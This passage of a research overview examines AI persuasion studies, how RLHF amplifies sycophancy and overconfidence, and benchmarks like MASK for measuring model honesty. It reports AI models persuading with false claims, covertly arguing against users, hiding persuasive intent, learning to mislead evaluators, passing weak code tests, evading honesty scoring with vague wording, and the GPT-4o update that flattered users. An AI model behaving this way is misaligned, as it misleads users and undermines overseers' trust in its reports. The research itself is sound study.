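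The AI, again instructed to use facts, shifted opinion more than any group of humans did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation than before, but were not significantly more persuasive.

The researchers also handicapped the AI by making it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

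| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, although its conversations had almost as many turns. Judging by the average lengths, it made roughly one claim every 30 words, while the unrestricted AI made one every 50. It still persuaded people less, so the total number of claims seems to matter more than their density. But the restriction also slowed the AI's replies, and the long waits may have made it less persuasive too.

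Confident wording does not explain why the AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders. The AI used fewer hedges than they did, but it also used fewer words of emphasis, such as "definitely" or "completely", so its prose was more plain than forceful. Its advantage did not shrink when the researchers controlled for these words statistically. The researchers did not deliberately vary the wording, however, so hedges could still weaken an argument.

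### Evidence or the appearance of evidence?

A long list of claims could persuade people in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish between these. Each claim might make people slightly more convinced. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case the list would persuade through its style.

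Length alone is probably not responsible, because the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had. This is mild evidence that people had weighed at least some of the arguments, since earlier research suggests that opinions fade faster when people form them without much thought.

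Yet people could not tell which claims to trust. True and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A false statistic is still content, since it would support the conclusion if it were true. But a listener who can't check it gets only the appearance of evidence. In lens model terms, the number of claims is a cue that people use heavily. In the 2025 experiments this cue was often misleading, because the conditions with the most claims tended to be the least accurate.

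This factual style has little in common with bluntness beyond a lack of hedges. Blunt answers are short, but these chatbots were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of detail.

### Taking the evidence away

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The evidence might have caused the change, but so might the AI's patience or the participants' respect for a machine. The clearest way to test whether the evidence mattered is to remove it.

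A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of these dialogues on 1,297 people. The dialogues still reduced belief when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when participants were asked to debate it. They also worked when the AI was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. They failed only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using counterevidence.

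The AI thus had no detectable effect when it had only its manner to persuade with. The concise version still worked, which suggests that a few facts can be enough if they address a person's actual reasons. However, each version had only about 160 participants, so the experiment was better at showing that an effect had disappeared than at comparing the effects that remained. A cooler or shorter version could have been somewhat more or less persuasive than the original.

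In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested 955 people and found that the dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. Respect for a machine therefore doesn't explain the effect either.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds to persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), chatting with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, but this may be partly because a conversation has room for more claims. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

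Evidence can also lead people away from the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. The instruction removed material that the false case depended on, which would have mattered less if the models had persuaded people through tone.

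### The same words from a different source

Few of these comparisons hold the arguments constant. When researchers kept the arguments the same and varied the tone, tone made no clear difference with Cheng and colleagues' advisers and only a limited difference with the flood-barrier assistant.

Another approach is to keep the whole text constant and change only its supposed author. If people assume that machines are impartial, a message should persuade them more when they think an AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the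 rest nothing about its author.

The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Support differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. Most participants believed the label (94.6% in the AI group and 89.3% in the human group). The labels did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was.

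These results don't support the machine heuristic, but they don't rule it out for other kinds of text. Gallegos and colleagues asked GPT-4o for logical messages that cited evidence and experts. They suggest that readers find this style credible whoever the author is, and that a label might hurt the credibility of a personal story more. They also chose policies that few people had strong views about, to give the messages a good chance of persuading someone.

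Labels may matter more when readers have little else to judge, as with a headline that makes a claim without giving reasons. In University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 people, described in The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*, an AI label made headlines less credible, even when they were true or a human had written them.

### A neutral manner and a hidden purpose

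One fear is that chatbots that seem neutral could use slanted arguments to persuade people who would resist an open attempt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

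Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If a neutral manner made slant much more persuasive, the covert chatbot should have shifted attitudes more.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of manner, because the covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, which they may seldom have done, while the open conversation was about persuading them from the start. The covert group may therefore have heard far fewer arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

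Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, came closer to isolating the effect of a hidden purpose. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy using facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers told everyone that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, but varied what else people learned about the chatbot.

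| What participants saw | Change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, perhaps because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Seeing the instructions cut the effect by half. People who saw them also argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was the same for every group, since its software had no information about which group a person was in.

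A factual manner therefore seems to hide some of a chatbot's purpose, even from people who know a campaign is behind it. Part of the drop may be a reaction to the instruction to conceal the goal, which itself sounds dishonest. That might be why the believers in *Just the facts* still changed their minds after hearing that this was the AI's goal. General warnings can help as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people, of a short notice that chatbots may be instructed to persuade and so give biased or selective information.

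Hiding a purpose can make an argument more persuasive, but the eight-week experiment suggests that it can't make up for a lack of opportunity to argue.

### What people say and what moves them

People's ratings of a chatbot don't reliably predict how far it persuades them, as they should if style worked mainly by making the chatbot seem trustworthy. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human, but donations did not differ between the groups.

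Ratings and behaviour did agree in the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve, raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers. People also rated it higher on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them. The researchers suspect that the higher ratings across all questions partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, the ratings were partly a result of the persuasion, and asking people why they gave would not reveal the cause.

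People can also give high ratings to an AI that misleads them. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it debunked one, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. To debunk a theory, the AI has to tell people that an idea they find plausible is wrong, which may make it seem less collaborative no matter how good its evidence is.

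People may not notice when an AI influences them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

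## What training on human ratings does with these biases

One rater who slightly favours confident wording changes one vote. But a reward model learns from many thousands of votes, so a slight preference shared by many raters can change the answers everyone gets.

### From a 55% preference to an 88% habit

Suppose a chatbot can give only two answers to a question, a confident wrong one and a hedged right one. Before training on ratings, it gives each answer half the time. Suppose also that raters who see both choose the wrong one 55% of the time.

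A reward model usually learns its scores, written r, through the same Bradley-Terry formula that the Arena uses to rank models. Run backwards, the formula turns a 55% chance of being chosen into a difference in score of

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

where ln is the natural logarithm. The wrong answer therefore scores 0.20 higher than the right one.

Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour. A standard way to write this goal is to maximise

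average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities of giving each answer have moved from the original ones. It is zero if they have not moved. β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so you work out the right-hand side for every answer, then divide each by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.1, the wrong answer's extra 0.20 multiplies its odds by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The even split becomes about 88 to 12 in favour of the wrong answer.

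| β | How often the trained chatbot gives the wrong, confident answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave the wrong answer before training. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that started at 1% would end at about 7%. By the same arithmetic, if raters had chosen the right answer 55% of the time, training would have raised its share to 88%.

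The example is much simpler than real training. A real chatbot could also give a right and confident answer, which raters would presumably choose over the other two. Training might then mostly teach it to stop hedging, which would do harm on questions where it should hedge. A real reward model also predicts how raters would judge new answers from a limited number of votes. Training never quite reaches the best possible solution, and developers usually also reward other things, such as correctness.

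Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out a general version for agreement with a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one above, so a larger value means stronger training.) They show that light training increases such agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose they take 55% of the votes in each of nine comparisons and 5% in a tenth. They then score about 0.20 higher than correcting answers in each of the nine and 2.94 lower in the tenth. The one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences, leaving agreeing answers 0.11 lower on average, so training would reduce agreement.

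Shapira and colleagues then measured real reward models. For each of a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the number of candidates grew, picking the highest-scoring answer produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Selection therefore amplified the difference in scores, which on most of these prompts favoured the correction.

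### Hedging and stated confidence

The bias against hedges appears in both votes and reward models. For *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score the openings of answers about capital cities, without the answers themselves. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

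The human choices behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore leaned towards plain statements, with neither hedges nor emphasis, which people also readily rely on.

Zhou and colleagues call this a bias against uncertainty. The human figures don't quite establish that, because the hedged texts may have been wrong more often. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence, since the openings it scored contained no answer that could be wrong, though these fragments differ from the full answers it learned from and may have produced unusual scores. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF and the reverse afterwards, which fits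 Hosking and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 was unusually assertive for its quality.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, but the pattern has lasted. *One Bias After Another* proposes that an unbiased reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer. All the reward models it tested ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. These results are close to the invented example, with reward models in place of the raters.

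In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied confidence stated as a number. They added random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to existing answers, then compared versions of the same answer with high and low scores. Reward models consistently favoured the high-score version, whether or not raters had originally chosen the answer. Models also gave themselves high confidence scores more often after RLHF than before.

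The paper says that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but its results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons. On maths problems that the model reasoned through step by step, the gap fell from 43.7 to 25.7 percentage points while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. These changes are almost the same size, so the gap probably shrank because the model answered more problems correctly while its stated confidence stayed about the same.

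### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what raters reward besides confidence. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it. Six points is about the size of the lean in the invented example, so an effect that small could still matter after training.

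They also tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored replies to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. Some replies agreed convincingly with the misconception, some only corrected it, and others corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The agreeing reply scored higher than the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

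The short correction is the bluntest of the three replies, and it did very badly. Brevity may not be the only reason, because people wrote the short corrections, while the agreeing replies were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model. Still, any credit people give blunt speakers for honesty did not keep these answers from doing badly. Crowdworkers compared only the agreeing replies and the explained corrections, without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

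Training on these scores had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

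*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked three open models through every stage of training. It measured how often the models abandoned a right answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions and protected the user's self-image. Much of this sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Sycophancy scores at that stage were at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

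This weakens the claim that raters are the main cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. The example answers in instruction tuning can come from existing chatbots, which may already reflect earlier raters' tastes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how a model can also acquire sycophancy from a "teacher" model during preference training. The three models that Yang and colleagues studied were also small, and a company that trains heavily on its own users' votes could get a different result.

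*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the answers people chose in three datasets were only somewhat more validating than those they rejected, and that ties were common. The largest differences were often where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they count how often a model changes its answer. A model may change its answer because the user's claim had a large effect or because it only slightly favored its original answer, and later training stages mostly affect how strongly it favors its answers.

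### Does training make errors harder to spot?

If training rewards whatever convinces raters, a chatbot might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one experiment, they trained a model using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right.

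Evaluators approved the trained model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the trained model was barely more accurate. On questions that both models got wrong, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

This result now looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. Wen has defended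 the design, arguing that real raters also lack time to check long texts.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and their criticism gives no reason to doubt that those evaluators were misled. But when a model can't find the right answer and the reward model scoring it can't recognise that answer, training can improve little except the model's arguments. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training when answers can't be checked than about training on ratings in general.

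### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a widely used product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which the company describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

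The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each one promising. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

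Someone who presses the thumbs-up button is usually rating a reply to their own message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent people, because a user with a mistaken belief also judges the answer that corrects it. They haven't tested the conjecture, but the GPT-4o episode fits it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the new model's sycophancy, a failure that matters for honesty ratings. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the model based on the positive user data, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in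 GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Correcting the reward

If the fault lies in the reward, a developer can try to correct it before training the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues did this for formatting with a separate score that they could discard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried a more general method on five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared reward models' choices between the two versions with the majority choice of three people. The reward models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time, averaged over the five features.

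To correct this, they added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took an answer raters had rejected, exaggerated the unwanted feature in it, and paired it with the answer raters had chosen. This gave the reward model more examples in which the rejected answer had the feature. The model's disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and its scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and sycophancy.

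Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the invented example, the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.20 for the wrong answer, which restores the even split. Their proposal is theoretical and requires a way to detect agreement. As they point out, agreement can be implicit or take the form of selective framing, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector relies mainly on phrases such as "you're absolutely right", the model could learn to agree without them.

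Leng and colleagues rewarded calibration instead. One of their methods retrains the reward model to favour high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without its confidence rating, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains another point if the model says it is certain and loses a point if it claims no confidence. For an answer 1 point below average, the effects reverse. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

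| Training | Gap between confidence and accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 71.8% | 59% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 76.4% | 58% |
| Retrained reward model | 12.1 | 77.1% | 56% |
| Adjusted reward | 4.6 | 77.0% | 58% |

The adjusted reward nearly closed the gap without reducing accuracy. But the last column, where guessing would give 50%, hardly changed. The model seems to have lowered its confidence in all its answers rather than become better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A user would get a more realistic impression of how often it errs but little help in deciding which answers to check. Neither method uses the true answers, so both treat a high score from the reward model as a sign of quality. If raters' tastes have distorted that score, the model may learn to express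 confidence in whatever raters like.

### Checkable answers instead of ratings

For some tasks, a developer can replace raters with a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs a piece of code. The model gets a reward if the result is right, so nobody's taste in wording affects the reward. Two of the models in the study by Yang and colleagues were trained this way after preference training, so their scores before and after this stage give some idea of whether it reduces sycophancy.

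| Kind of sycophancy | Model | After preference training | After training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer under pressure | OLMo 3 | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Sycophancy increased in five of the six comparisons, though most of the changes were small. The researchers compared whole stages of training and did not isolate the reward, so the results don't show that checkable rewards cause sycophancy. But the results also give no sign that such rewards remove sycophancy a model already has. Solving equations correctly may teach a model little about how to respond when someone tells it their politics.

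A check can also be too easy to pass. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, evaluators approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. A reward that counts only right and wrong answers also gives a model no reason to hedge, because a wrong guess scores no lower than an admission of doubt.

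Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and three commercial models choose between an ordinary answer and a sycophantic version of it. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while the models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

### Training a model to sound blunt

Training against flattery could produce a model that sounds blunt but still agrees too readily. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it can produce the right answer, from sycophantic praise, such as telling users they are brilliant. It finds that these are separate behaviours inside a model, so removing much of the praise could leave the agreement in place.

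Some training data would encourage this. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a sycophantic rewrite, the model calls a question about exercise "insightful" and tells the user they are "absolutely right" to ask, though the user has made no claim that could be false. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to give gushing replies lower scores. It might still give a high score to the calm, neutral reply that excused the deceitful boyfriend. Since Cheng and colleagues found approval about as convincing in neutral prose as in warm prose, a model trained to be blunter in this way could mislead users just as much.

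No published experiment seems to have trained a model only to give less praise and then measured how often it agrees with users. Some tests would also overstate any improvement. One of the three that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation and indirect advice as sycophancy, so a model could improve its score on those parts by sympathising less and giving orders, without any change in its judgments. Similarly, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour after the GPT-4o episode, but choosing a blunter tone would not necessarily give them a more independent judgment.

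The opposite risk is that training goes too far. In the experiment with counterfactual pairs, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did even before the correction. The extra training widened that gap, and the models' overall rate of disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, which is the right word if the aim is to predict what people like. If the aim is honesty, a reward model that favors flattery less than people do may be an improvement. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were true, so the experiment can't show whether the change was an improvement or an overcorrection. They also didn't train a chatbot on the corrected reward models, so they couldn't observe whether it would become too harsh.

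A chatbot that overcorrects would dispute true claims. Suppose, in another invented example, that users make 100 claims, 70 of them true, and a chatbot agrees with them all. It is wrong 30 times. Its developer then trains it to push back, and it disputes half of the true claims and half of the false ones. It now agrees with 15 false claims and disputes 35 true ones, so it is wrong 50 times. A test that counted only agreement with false claims would show that sycophancy had fallen by half.

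## How to test honesty without rewarding a style

A developer who trains a chatbot to flatter less needs to know whether it has become more honest or only blunter. Asking people how honest it seems won't settle that, because its tone may affect their answers. Researchers can avoid relying on readers' impressions by comparing a chatbot's answers with each other, or with estimates of how sure the model is. But style can still affect the score through the scoring rules, the definitions or the AI models that grade the answers.

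### Statements and beliefs

The MASK benchmark compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Ren and colleagues built each of its 1,500 examples around a statement with one detail left open, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. An AI judge extracts that detail from both sets of responses, and a program compares the results.

The program's input excludes the prose, so a curt "11.4%" and a friendly paragraph that gives the same figure should get the same score. The AI judge reads the prose and can misinterpret it. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdict matched theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements after removing the pressure to lie. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive answers.

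In 2025, ten well-known models lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and none openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Scores have since risen. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard reports the share of 500 private examples on which a model did not lie. In October 2026, four models, including a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that reasons before answering, shared first place with scores between 94% and 96%.

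A model can score high without usually saying what it believes. The judge classifies noncommittal wording such as "some people say" as evasion, which doesn't count as a lie. A model also can't be counted as lying if its neutral answers are too inconsistent to reveal a belief. Scale Labs reports that evasion and lack of belief together make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If that range holds for a model that scores 96%, the model stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases.

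Vague wording can therefore raise a score. Suppose a blunt model tells the truth in 70 of 100 cases and lies in 30, while an evasive model tells the truth in 30, lies in 30 and dodges 40. Both score 70%, although half of the evasive model's definite statements are lies. In an online discussion with Ren and colleagues, a commenter proposed leaving evasions out of the score, since evasion is not obviously honest or dishonest. That would give the blunt model 70% and the evasive one 50%, but it would also ignore deliberate vagueness, which is dishonest under Anthropic's constitution. Publishing the shares of honest, evasive and lying answers, as the original paper does, avoids having to choose between the two scores.

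The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission and questions of opinion. A chatbot that states only true facts, all chosen to favour one side, could get a perfect score.

Developers also disagree about when a false statement is a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines lying much as MASK does, as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* lists the card's deception rates as 0.43 for Grok 4, and 0.49 and 0.46 for the two versions of Grok 4.1. xAI later stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. Under the new rule, its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%.

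The new rule and any improvement in the models both contribute to that fall, and the published figures don't separate them. The rule is defensible because an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But some of MASK's examples involve writing text, such as a press release, that could deceive people outside the conversation, who may read it as fact even if the model is playing a part for the user.

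### Stated and internal confidence

MASK reduces each response to a single detail, so it can't penalise a model for saying "certainly" when it is unsure. Measures of faithful confidence do this by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how sure the model is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's written reasoning as:

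faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the model's internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. A step with a D of 0.9 and a C of 0.6 scores 0.7. Neither bluntness nor hedging raises the score by itself, since a blunt statement scores well when the model's confidence is high and badly when it is low.

A simple average of these scores could still reward a model that never hedges. Suppose a model always sounds completely sure, but its internal confidence is 0.9 for 90 answers and 0.1 for the other 10. Its average score is 0.82, because its tone is close to its internal confidence in most answers. Researchers can instead average the scores at each confidence level and then average the results, which gives (0.9 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.5. Gani and colleagues use a version of this method.

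An AI judge rates D using examples based on how people interpret hedges. On short texts, its ratings had a .88 correlation with people's. Estimating C is harder, and the researchers tried three methods. One uses the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. Another combines word probabilities with the model's internal activity and carries forward uncertainty from earlier steps. The third has the model continue from the same point ten times and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step. These are the average faithfulness scores for two models.

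| Method of estimating internal confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Internal activity | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B seems more faithful than QwQ-32B by the first two methods, and less faithful by repeated continuations. The gaps are small, but a developer who used only one method could pick the one that favoured its own model. Gani and colleagues also found that training models to reason did not by itself make their wording more faithful, and that prompts that helped ordinary models mostly failed on reasoning models.

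A model can be honest about its confidence and still be wrong most of the time. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 6.3% right on a set of very hard expert questions. Its reasoning averaged 0.68 for decisiveness, and estimates of its internal confidence ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. On average, it sounded about as sure as it was, but that confidence was far too high for its accuracy.

A model might also use hedges consistently but differently from people. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, it would fail a test based on how people read the word, though a user could learn how the model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked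 how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from other sets. Every model did worse when the subject changed. Most ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A hedge may therefore be informative even when the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information.

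Readers also interpret hedges differently. One may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, so Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of values. A test that gives each hedge a single number leaves out this disagreement.

### Mirrored political questions

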